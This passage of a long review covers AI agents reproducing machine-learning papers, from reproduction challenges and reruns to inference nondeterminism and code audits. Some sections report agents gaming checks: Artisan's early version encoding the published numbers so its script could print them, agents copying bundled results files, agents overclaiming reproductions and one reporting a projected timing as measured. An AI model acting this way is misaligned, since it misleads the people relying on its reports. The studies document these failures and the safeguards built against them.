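The total of 35,908 claims probably counts many claims more than once, because an average of about three logbooks covered each paper. The total works out to 16 claims per paper but only 5.3 per logbook, and the two leading participants' logbooks also averaged between five and six claims.

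The 51% and 12% figures don't measure the conference's reproducibility rate. The 51% includes papers for which agents verified one claim out of five, and a paper with several logbooks had several chances to be counted. The 12% leaves out papers that nobody tested properly. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts and tests at limited scale, neither of which shows that a result is wrong.

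Money partly explains the limited scale. Hugging Face gave $20 in GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, enough for ten hours on an H100 at $2 an hour. The prizes also rewarded quantity. In a discussion thread started by ProCreations, the participant in second place, another user recalculated the leaderboard from the published verdicts. A verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy result one and an inconclusive result none. The two leaders submitted 363 and 352 logbooks, nearly 20 a day each, and the whole gap between them came from claims that earned less than full points.

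### One judge and two opposite verdicts

The language model GLM-5.2 graded every logbook. According to *RECLAIM*, it was told not to trust each logbook's own assessment, and the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the organisers would also read the winners' logbooks before awarding prizes.

The user who recalculated the leaderboard found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The judge had marked 267 of ProCreations' claims as falsified, but had marked 142 of these, in identical wording, as verified in other participants' logbooks.

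One of these claims was a mathematical result that should hold for a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested exactly 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the result failed. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that the result held. It also saw a failure at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its conclusion with evidence. Both received two points, although the test at 2/3 was clearly the better experiment.

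Each verdict is a grade for a logbook, so readers need the log to know what the verdict implies about the paper. The event's raw results are therefore more useful than its totals.

Abid reports that the agents found real errors, and that several authors had confirmed them and begun corrections. The errors included a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler tokens that make inputs the same length. In another case, counterexamples appeared only late in a run, so short experiments missed them.

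Reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications. This is a serious drawback of automated checking, because an agent can report an error in a paper within a few hours, but the paper's authors may need days to show that the agent was wrong. Abid concludes that people still have to look for flawed assumptions, interpret behaviour over long runs and judge qualitative results.

### Reruns of the conference's top papers

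The company SAI used AI agents to try to reproduce the results of the 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that 104 of these papers had open code and that SAI completed 105 reruns, but doesn't explain the difference. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight of those.

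Part of the shortfall comes from experiments that SAI never finished. The median paper scored 28% to 30% when these counted against it. Excluding the experiments that SAI did not run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for raises the median to 42% to 50%. Even then, an agent typically reproduced at most half of a paper's claims.

The press made these results sound worse than they are. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports that 58 of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims could not be reproduced. Those 58 are the papers that did not pass the 40% mark, so SAI may have reproduced a third of the claims in some of them. The article rightly warns that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud.

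SAI's cost estimates are probably its most useful result for systems researchers. 机器之心 reports that a full rerun of one paper would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. Rerunning 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Four papers depended on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can now repeat those experiments.

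### What agents do with code, data and weights

*RECLAIM* measured how much a paper's artifacts help an agent reproduce its results. It started with 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, an agent identified the central claim and the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting that claim. For a paper on SharpZO, a method for adapting vision-language models, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a standard satellite image dataset.

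The agent then checked whether it could fetch the code, data and trained weights. It counted anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a request for permission as unavailable. This test is stricter than that of Coakley and colleagues, who counted links. Of the 687 papers the agent sorted, 5% had blocked artifacts and another 5% had no experiments. People then audited the pool from which the team chose its 100 test papers.

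| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers | Reproduced by the best agent overall |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, but the data was public | 13% | 4 of 33 (12%) |

The agent in the last column ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better without code, reproducing 5 of 33. If the papers had the same mix of release types as the conference, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent would reproduce about 30% of them.

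The gap between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the first two could be. For the other three agents, releasing the weights made little difference. So the results are stronger evidence for the value of releasing code than of releasing weights. They do not prove that code causes the difference, because authors chose what to release, and papers without code may also be harder to follow or less sound.

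These rates are also lower than the best agents could achieve, because the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Recent models have nearly reached the top score on CORE-Bench, but that benchmark includes only papers whose code was known to work. With an ordinary paper, an agent must first find out whether the released code works.

### Three quarters of the failures came before a sound measurement

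Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs in *RECLAIM*. It traced every reported number to the command that produced it and recalculated some results from the saved outputs. An agent that copied its number from the paper scored zero. Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, with one person grading each run without seeing the model's score. The model's judgments of which runs had succeeded agreed with theirs with an F1 of 0.82.

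The agents often misjudged whether they had reproduced a result. Across 400 runs, they claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader found 73. One agent claimed 43 when the grader found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the grader found 27. Anyone who uses an agent to check a paper therefore needs its logs as well as its conclusion.

A language model also sorted the runs by what happened in them:

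| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
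| Copied a number that came with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(The first row is one short of 73 because the model put one successful run in a different row.)

About three quarters of the labelled failures therefore ended without a sound measurement to compare with the paper's, so they give almost no evidence about whether the paper is right. Even the 76 runs that missed the target are ambiguous, because nobody repeated those experiments by hand on the same machines. The agent, the random seed, the hardware or a wrong number in the paper could have caused the mismatch.

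Five of one agent's eight installation failures on papers with a complete release came from software packages that had no version for the Arm processors in the team's computers. For seven papers, the released configuration or model description gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper. An agent could therefore fail to reproduce the result through no fault of its own, whichever setting it used.

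The agents also gave up early. Failed runs used an average of 29% of their GPU budget. On the experiments with the largest GPU budget, 96 hours on an H100, the agents used 6.2% of the hours and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. *RECLAIM* suggests that papers that need more compute are also more complicated, since they more often require a full training run.

A run cost $12.21 on average, compared with SAI's median estimate of $8,900 for a paper, mainly because the team chose the cheapest experiment that supported one claim, while SAI priced all of a paper's experiments. Both choices are sensible, but a paper that passes the team's test has had only one claim checked, at its smallest published scale.

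### Turning a table into a script

A confirmed result is more useful if other people can repeat the check without the agent. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026), an agent called Artisan receives a paper, one of its tables and a link to the artifacts, and must write a script that produces the table from those artifacts. The finished script runs without a language model, so a reader can inspect it, run it again or change a setting.

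An AI agent can skip the reproduction by writing a script that prints the published numbers. When Baek and Pradel gave an early version of their agent the full table, it encoded the numbers in an unreadable form and had the script decode them. They now replace the digits with question marks, so the agent sees the table's layout but not its values.

When the agent submits a script, a program runs it in a fresh software environment and compares the output with the published table. If some numbers are wrong, the agent sees which ones are right and gets question marks for the rest, so it can keep working without seeing the correct values.

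Hidden digits do not stop an agent from copying a results file that came with the artifacts. For one paper, the agent found a finished summary in the download and wrote a script that displayed it. The output would match perfectly without showing whether the experiment works. A second check therefore uses a language model to read the script and reject it if it only copies results. Other agents did the same in nine *RECLAIM* runs, where they reported a number that came with the code.

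The AI agent Artisan produced acceptable scripts for reproducing 44 of 60 tables from 23 software-engineering papers. It took an average of $0.45 and 48 minutes per table. Baek and Pradel also used it to find 20 previously unknown errors in the papers or their artifacts.

Baek and Pradel's agent, Artisan, reproduced 44 of 60 tables. This result measures the agent's performance rather than the share of papers that are reproducible, because Baek and Pradel had already confirmed by hand that all 60 tables could be reproduced. They also chose only recent artifacts that produce the same output on every run and need no special hardware, which excludes most tables in systems papers. Latency measurements vary between runs, so a version of Artisan for systems papers would need an agreed tolerance for each number, as well as the right GPU.

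### Small tests of claims about speed

*PaperBench* was an early attempt to have agents rebuild whole papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 ICML papers from scratch and divided each paper into many small tasks for grading. Agents therefore get credit for a correct component even if the final experiment fails. This grading is less useful for testing a speed claim, because a server can have every component the paper describes and still be slow.

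A scaled-down experiment can even fail to test the original claim at all. PipeSD, from an ICML 2026 paper, divides a language model's work between a local device and the cloud. Its developers report average speed-ups of 1.16 to 2.16 times and cloud energy savings of 14.3% to 25.3%. For the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena sent ten maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, and recorded the number of correct answers and the length of each answer.

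This test did not use PipeSD or a local device, and it did not measure speed or energy. JIghomena nevertheless labelled four of the six claims "toy", including the energy saving, and described one result as "directionally consistent" with the paper. JIghomena marked the main speed-up "inconclusive", saying that testing it would require reinforcement learning, which has nothing to do with the claim. In a logbook on SPEED-Bench, a benchmark for the same kind of technique, JIghomena used five maths problems and again verified nothing. Two logbooks are too few to establish how common such tests were, but in these cases a "toy" result did not always come from a smaller version of the original experiment.

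A faithful small-scale test can mislead about a systems claim, because speed-ups such as those of dLoRA and LoRazor change with scale. An agent might run LoRazor correctly on one GPU with four adapters and find a gain of 12%, but this would neither confirm nor refute the threefold gain that LoRazor's developers reported with 128 adapters.

Most of the agents' successes were reruns of the authors' code, so they repeated any unfair settings in the original comparison. In *RECLAIM*, 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' main program.

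Some checks take little compute, whatever the scale of the original experiment. According to 机器之心, SAI found a paper that claimed to train only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while 6.31% were trained in the released model. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations challenged six claims in a paper on relational reasoning by recalculating figures from the paper's own tables, which took a few seconds and didn't require running a model. The paper reports a 45% drop in scores on one group of tasks, but ProCreations calculates a drop of 26 points, or 35%. If that arithmetic is right, the paper's figures are inconsistent, though a rerun would still be needed to find out which one is wrong.

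## Experiments on how setup details and documentation change results

The cause of a failed rerun is seldom clear, because the rerun usually differs from the original experiment in several ways at once. Experimenters can isolate a cause by changing only one thing, as Anwar and Keshvadi did when they turned on chunked prefill in vLLM. Other researchers have done the same with the engine, the hardware, the number format, the library versions and the code's documentation.

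### The same models on six programs

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and on Hugging Face's general-purpose Transformers library, which served as the reference. The four tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), science (GPQA), factual questions (SimpleQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

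Pape and colleagues kept the weights, prompts, number format and GPU the same, sent one request at a time, and ran every combination with 12 random seeds. The engines used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, so the seed should have made no difference. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for three of the models and speed for a fourth.

| Program | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B | Tokens per second, Qwen3 30B |
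|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5% | 84.2% | 90.8% | 12 |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 83.9% | 90.5% | 127 |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 137 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 94 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 132 |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 74.3% | 90.8% | 101 |

The gap of 16.6 percentage points between the best and worst program in the DeepSeek column is the largest in the main experiment, which used an H100 GPU. It widened to 17.2 points when Pape and colleagues repeated the test on L40 GPUs. Across all 20 combinations of model and test in the main experiment, the median gap was 3.3 points, and some gaps were below 0.1.

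Two default settings explain most of the largest gaps. Ollama and LMDeploy add a start-of-text marker to the DeepSeek model's prompts, which already begin with one. Removing the extra marker raised LMDeploy's score to 78.2%, within three questions (out of 1,319) of Transformers, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. Turning off the penalty raised its DeepSeek score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra marker raised it by 7.4. These gains add up to more than the whole gap, so the two effects must overlap. For Llama 3.1, the two gains add up to 10.0 points, close to Ollama's shortfall of 9.9.

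Speed optimisations also changed scores, but in no consistent direction. Turning off the caching of shared prompt prefixes raised Ollama's DeepSeek score on GPQA by 3.5 points and lowered llama.cpp's by 0.5. GPQA has only 198 questions, so a 3.5-point difference is seven questions, which is weak evidence that one engine is more accurate than another.

For systems research, the speed column matters more. SGLang was 11 times as fast as Transformers but only 8% faster than vLLM, so a research group could truthfully report either figure by choosing its baseline. (These speeds are for single requests and do not predict throughput under load.)

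Answer length can also distort a speed comparison. On GPQA, Ollama's answers with the DeepSeek model were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference answers. If two servers each produce 100 tokens a second, the one whose answers are half as long will finish twice as many requests.

Readers often cannot tell which engine a research team used. Pape and colleagues used a language model to identify 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open-weight models. Of the 2,257 papers without code, 36% named the engine. Of the 6,098 that linked directly to GitHub, 63% had a repository that listed the software it needed.

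### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Even with matching defaults, two machines can produce different text from the same model and prompt. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078:

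(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

In the first line, the two small numbers together are just large enough that the result rounds up. In the second, each is too small on its own to change the result. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

A language model computes most of its values as sums of many products. The GPU splits each sum into parts and combines the partial totals in an order that depends on the kernel, the small GPU program that does the computation. Nvidia's library chooses the kernel based on the type of GPU and the shape of the matrices, which depends on the batch size, the number of requests the engine processes together. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave this library identical inputs in seven matrix shapes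 on three types of GPU. Even in FP32, no shape produced bit-identical results on all three.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), argues that results vary on a single machine mainly because the load on a server changes, and the batch size with it. The same request can therefore get a different answer depending on what other users are doing. The article disputes the common explanation that the variation arises because processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

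The repeated runs by Pape and colleagues mostly fit this explanation. With one request at a time, most engines got exactly the same score with all 12 seeds on every test except SimpleQA. vLLM was the main exception. Its GPQA score for one 30-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so batch size cannot be the only cause.

### From rounding errors to different answers

A rounding difference changes the text only where the two most probable tokens are almost tied. Cooper and colleagues found that at about 1% of positions, the first choice was at most about 10% more likely than the second. Switching to another type of GPU in BF16 typically changed that ratio by about 6%. These figures imply a chance of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000 that any given token will change, and after the first change the rest of the answer continues from a different text. If p is the chance per token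 and L the number of tokens, the share of answers that change is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.002, about 45% of 300-token answers would change, and almost all 3,000-token answers would. This explains why reasoning models, which write long answers, are the least repeatable. Cooper and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to predict how many answers would change, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured figure.

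In tests of three models on four sets of questions in BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and the questions. On a single GPU, up to 25% of comparisons between runs differed because the batches were not the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the attention code inside one engine altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

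Scores change much less than these figures suggest, because a different text often contains the same final answer. Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 configurations, using two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In BF16, the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the configurations, compared with zero in FP32. But AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has more problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 in BF16 and 0.1 in FP32. When Pape and colleagues repeated GSM8K on an L40 instead of an H100, no engine's score changed by more than a point.

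Answer length is less stable than correctness. For the same DeepSeek model on MATH500, Yuan and colleagues found that the length of the answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of 2,774 tokens in BF16 and 139 in FP32. Such differences may cancel out over thousands of requests, but a few very long answers can decide the result of a short speed test.

Engineers can remove most of this variation, but doing so can slow computation or use more memory. Running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on every GPU, after which only one answer still changed, in one of their 12 combinations of model and test. They also report that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, which make results independent of batch size on one type of GPU, slow matrix multiplication by about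 20%. A group that switched to reproducible kernels just for a speed experiment would therefore be testing a different system.

Some apparent hardware effects come from changes in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When tests by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, GPUs that otherwise agreed appeared to differ on up to 37.6% of problems. The researchers used a fixed date for all the results they report.

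### Library versions

Pape and colleagues tested one release of each engine, so their experiment does not show how much updating an engine changes the results. The clearest figures on updates come from labour statistics. In *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025), researchers reran their estimates with three sets of library versions. With the original versions, all eight output files were identical byte for byte. With newer numerical libraries, no estimate changed by more than 0.01 of a person.

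A newer minor release of the boosting library, which builds the decision trees behind the estimates, made a much larger difference. Regional estimates of the working-age population changed by up to 38,900 people and one industry's share by 1.3 percentage points, although the national labour force estimate changed by only 1,050. The researchers now treat an update of that library as a change of method. It is hard to predict which library will matter most, which is a good reason to record the versions of all of them.

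Many research teams do not record their software environment. Blum and Schenkel (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility*, examined 151,759 GitHub repositories linked to computer-science papers and found files describing the environment in 46.6%. Those files often list a library without a version number, so anyone who installs it later gets the newest release. A new release can change the results of even basic arithmetic. Blum and Schenkel describe an update to NumPy, the most widely used numerical library for Python, that changed the order of additions in a dot product and therefore its rounding.

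### Variation between machines and runs

Results also vary between runs when nobody changes the setup on purpose, as they did on Anwar and Keshvadi's two identically configured clusters. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, collected figures for a much wider range of experiments. Five people, each on a separate server, reran experiments from 36 papers presented at ICML 2026, all starting from the same released code. Wang and colleagues kept 1,029 published numbers that agreed with these reruns. For 328 of them (32%), the five results were spread over more than 10% of the published value. (The 328 include 21 numbers published as zero, for which no percentage exists.)

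The 32% reflects random seeds and the choices of the five people as well as machine variation, and most of the papers are not about systems. Still, a single run would have made about a third of these numbers look more exact than they are.

Wang and colleagues divide any measurement into three parts:

measured result = expected result + shift from a different setup + random variation

Extra runs reduce the uncertainty from random variation but don't correct a shift caused by the setup. A hundred runs of a badly configured baseline give a precise estimate of its speed in that configuration, not of its speed when configured well.

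They also use the five reruns to decide how close a new result must be. If s is the standard deviation of the five, a new result agrees when it lies within

2.78 × s × √(1 + 1 ÷ 5) ≈ 3.04 × s

of their average, or within 1% if that is wider. The rule is fair to noisy experiments but not very demanding. If five reruns of the invented server showed an average speedup of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, anything from 1.4 to 2.6 would count as a reproduction.

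### Raw code and refined packages

Wang and colleagues used the 1,029 numbers from 387 experiments to test how much improving artifacts helps. They randomly chose 50 ICML papers with code, then dropped 14 that had missing artifacts, needed too much computing or depended on closed models. They also excluded numbers in the remaining 36 papers that the five people could not reproduce, so every task was known to be possible.

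Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, then worked through each paper as an agent and built a refined package with four parts:

- cleaned code, with bugs repaired and missing pieces added
- a setup for the software environment, with compatible versions and the data
- launch scripts for each experiment
- a guide that explains the settings, the repairs and how to calculate each reported number

Four AI agents attempted every task in fresh sessions, once with the authors' raw code and once with the package. They had 24 hours per paper and eight H100 GPUs. An attempt succeeded if its number agreed with the reruns and a second AI agent, which audited the attempt, found no violation such as a copied result. Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times and report averages.

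| Agent's model | Success, raw code | Success, package | Model cost, raw code | Model cost, package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | $3,165 | $2,512 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | $1,726 | $1,317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | $3,480 | $2,865 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | $392 | $326 |

Weaker agents gained the most from the package. With it, Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly outperformed Opus 5 working from raw code, at less than a tenth of the cost. Part of an agent's apparent skill at reproducing papers is therefore skill at guessing details that were left out.

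The gain also appears in the six of the 36 papers that Wang and colleagues class as systems and optimisation, the category closest to this subject. According to their counts for individual papers, the agents' success on the 251 tasks from these six rose from between 65% and 93% with raw code to 98% or 99% with the package. But the tasks cover only the method each paper proposed, not the baselines, so an agent could reproduce every number for a new system without checking whether the comparison was fair.

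In the first evaluation, there were 813 cases across the four agents in which an agent failed with the raw code but succeeded with the package. In 348 of these, the agent had produced a wrong number with the raw code. In one case, the paper did not say how to combine several distances, and the agent reported their sum, 60, instead of their average, 15. In another, the released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label, and the agent measured a loss of 8.898. With the repaired code, it measured 2.288, close to the published 2.303.

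Another 255 had the right number but failed the audit. Two people checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones, 33 of them from raw code. The auditor had caught 31 of the 39 and wrongly rejected four valid results. In one of the invalid results, an agent had measured 32.5 seconds for a pass through the training data but reported 206 seconds, a projection from a partial run.

The package also turned 136 successes into failures. The largest group came from a paper on a sampling algorithm, where Opus 5 fell from 18 successes out of 19 to none. Opus 5 had run 55 rounds instead of 100 to finish in time, and the auditor rejected the affected results. Some of that paper's figures are rates per second, which also depend on what else the machine is running.

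### How much of the gain comes from documentation

The package adds to the original code as well as documenting it, so the whole gain cannot be credited to better writing. For FlashOptim, a memory-saving training method, it added 6,346 lines for experiments missing from the release. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the package's parts separately, with Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks from 12 papers. The agent succeeded on 73.9% of tasks with raw code and 93.0% with the full package. Removing the cleaned code lowered the full package's success rate by 5.2 points, removing the environment setup by 4.5, the guide by 3.8 and the launch scripts by 3.1.

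This experiment evaluated one agent once, so the ranking of the four parts is uncertain. The losses are also small because the remaining parts partly make up for whatever is missing. In a further test, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 81.2% of tasks when given the working folder from an earlier attempt by Opus 5, which contained code, scripts and logs but no guide or results. Someone else's unedited working files therefore gave more than a third of the improvement, and authors already have such files when they finish a paper.

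Building the packages cost $5,026 in model use, or about $140 per paper. At the savings in the table, other people would have to repeat all 36 papers 8 times with Sonnet 4.6, 9 times with Opus 5, 13 times with Sonnet 5 or 77 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash before the packages paid for themselves. Few papers attract that many reruns, so the better reason to build a package is the higher success rate. Wang and colleagues recommend that authors build the package before submission, when they can still correct any problems it exposes. They have not tested whether people benefit as much as agents do.

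### Setup items with evidence behind them

Most of these experiments measured answers, but systems papers mainly report speed, so the table adds speed evidence from earlier experiments where it exists.

| Item to report | Effect on answers | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and version, with changed defaults | Up to 17.2 points between programs (Pape and colleagues) | 8% between SGLang and vLLM on single requests, and 11-fold between SGLang and Transformers |
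| Batch size or load | Up to 25% of texts differ between runs on one GPU (Cooper and colleagues) | In Anwar and Keshvadi's test, delays grew sharply near a server's limit |
| Number format | Standard deviation on MATH500 of 1.0 point in BF16 and 0.1 in FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | FP32 takes about twice as long |
| Type and number of GPUs | 31% to 100% of texts differ, but GSM8K scores move by a point or less | The fastest engine changed with the GPU in *Bench360* |
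| Number of runs and their spread | Five reruns spread over more than 10% for 32% of numbers (Wang and colleagues, speeds included) | Median delays of 3.0, 3.3 and 10.1 seconds in three runs by Anwar and Keshvadi |
| Settings of the baseline | Ollama's repetition penalty cost one model 11.7 points | Chunked prefill cut a 64-fold gap in delay to 4-fold |

Only the number of runs requires extra computing. Each of the other items takes one line to report, but the engine's name alone is not enough, since "vLLM" referred to at least five different baselines in Kliukovkin's audit. Because of the extra start-of-text marker and the changing date, the list also needs the exact text that reaches the model after the engine and the template have modified it, which few checklists include. A researcher can record this text by saving one complete prompt from each engine.

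## Audits that compare papers with their code

A reader who has a paper's repository can check which code produced a result, which is easier than checking whether the result is right. For the invented server's claim of twice the throughput, an auditor would start from the chart that shows the doubling and look for the script that draws it, the logs that script reads, the load generator that wrote those logs, and the commands that started both engines. If no script starts the baseline, nobody can trace the doubling to code, even if the new server runs well. If there is one, the auditor can compare its settings with those in the paper.

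Referees rarely check a paper against its code. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals, including reviews by AI models. One scientist said of an AI model's finding that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out". Another said that checking code regularly would take too much time. NeurIPS authors fill in a reproducibility checklist, but referees seldom compare the answers with the repository. Several research groups have therefore used language models for these checks.

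### One hundred papers from NeurIPS 2025

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues describe AuditOwl, a program in which an AI agent checks a paper's claims against the code in its repository. They ran it on 100 empirical papers chosen at random from the conference's main track. Because the sample is random, the results can be generalized to the whole conference, unlike results from papers that volunteers pick for reproduction challenges.

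The agent's findings then went through a second, independent pass, designed to challenge them and remove false alarms.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers with retrievable code | 87 of 100 |
| Papers for which the agent located the code behind every result it traced | 8% |
| Discrepancies in the 87 papers | 609 (median of 7 per paper) |
| Discrepancies of high or medium severity | 388 (64%) |

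Each finding cites the relevant places in the paper and the code, so a person can check it quickly. For about half of the findings, the agent also wrote a small test program. If the invented group's load generator counted failed requests as completed, such a test could feed it one failed request and show that the count of completed requests still goes up.

Eleven machine-learning researchers evaluated 120 findings from 30 of the papers. They judged two (1.7%) incorrect and another ten correct but trivial, for a total of 10.0%. The Wilson interval for the share of incorrect findings is 0.5% to 5.9%, and the true uncertainty is a little wider because findings about the same paper are related. Even so, few of the 609 findings are likely to be incorrect.

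Most of the discrepancies were missing code or conflicts between paper and code. The agent also found many technical bugs and some serious methodological problems. Other studies contain examples of all four kinds.

An audit report at Agents4Science, a conference for research done by AI, describes an extreme case of missing code. The submission contained only data files, although its reproducibility statement claimed more. A milder case would be a repository that lacks only the script that averages several runs into a table.

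*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gives an example of a conflict between a paper and its code. The paper describes a layer that multiplies its input by one learned number and adds another, where both numbers can take any value. The code first passes both numbers through a function that limits them to between 0 and 1, so the layer can never amplify its input or subtract from it. Anyone who rebuilt the layer from the paper would train a different model.

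A technical bug is code that fails to do what its developers intended. For example, Wang and colleagues found a release in which all 10,000 validation images had the same label. A methodological problem occurs when the code works as intended but the experiment does not support the claim, as with the fixed batch size that Agrawal and colleagues found in the scripts for vLLM's baselines. In a speed comparison, methodological problems matter most.

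### How to read the 8%

The 8% is eight papers if the base is the whole sample, and seven if it is the 87 with code. It does not mean that most results lack code, because one untraceable number is enough to disqualify a paper. Suppose every paper had 20 results and the agent could find the code for each with a probability of 88%. It would then find all 20 in only

0.88^20 ≈ 0.08

or 8% of papers. Real gaps are probably less evenly spread, since a repository that omits one experiment usually omits all of that experiment's numbers.

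The 8% is also a minimum, because an agent can fail to find code that exists. One script may produce six tables when run with different options, and the repository may not document which options produce which table. Code for a baseline may sit in another project's repository. A person trying to reproduce the paper would face much the same problems, so the finding is still useful, but as a finding about documentation rather than missing code. Authors could clear up many such cases in a sentence. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system in which authors can reply to the agent's findings and revise their code.

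### Problems that users had already reported

Iversen and colleagues had people judge the agent's findings. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, instead compared agents' findings with users' complaints about the code. Most researchers publish their code on GitHub, where anyone can file an "issue" about a repository, and many issues come from users who could not reproduce a paper.

The team started from 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. It kept the 1,149 with at least one issue about reproducibility, which gave 7,553 issues. For each closed issue, it restored the repository to its state just before the issue was opened, so that the agent would see the unrepaired code. It also deleted the change history and blocked internet access. The agent then read the paper and the code, without running anything, and listed the problems it expected users to meet,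 starting with the most likely.

Another language model compared the first ten items on the list with the hidden issues. It recorded an exact match if the agent had found substantially the same problem, and a related match if the two problems overlapped but differed in detail, for example if they involved different missing files of the same kind. The best agent was OpenAI's coding tool Codex running GPT-5.5. The table gives its results on the 280 papers from ICLR 2026.

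| What the agent had to match | Exact matches only | Exact or related matches |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the paper's issues | 59.7% of papers | 89.7% of papers |
| All of the paper's issues | 34.8% of papers | 65.6% of papers |
| Each issue, counted separately | 25.4% of issues | 58.1% of issues |

The headline figure of about 90% is the highest of the six. The first four items on the agent's lists already gave around 80%, so the agent did not reach 90% by padding them. It is also unlikely to have memorized the issues, because most of the ICLR repositories became public after the models' training data ended.

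The study provides weaker evidence about false alarms. Li and colleagues ran the agents on repaired code for 150 issues that developers had since fixed, and the agents still reported the fixed problem at most 3.5% of the time. This tests only one possible false alarm per issue and ignores the other problems the agents listed. The team also examined 89 papers by hand where the agent's first item did not match the only issue that users had filed. All 89 items pointed to a plausible problem in the released files. That is reassuring, but the sample contains no repository known to be free of problems, so it cannot show how many problems an agent would wrongly report in one.

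### Conflicts between the method and the code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych set a narrower task. They counted a discrepancy only if the code did not faithfully implement the method in the paper. The code could differ from the paper, lack a step that the paper describes, or include an important component that the paper never mentions. They excluded bugs, as well as default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can select the paper's value.

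Their real cases come from GitHub issues and from published reproduction reports, mostly for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. They checked these by hand and kept 124. They then used two language models to check each case against the paper and the code, settled disagreements themselves, and ended with 92 cases from 72 papers. They also used GPT-5 to insert 543 discrepancies into other repositories.

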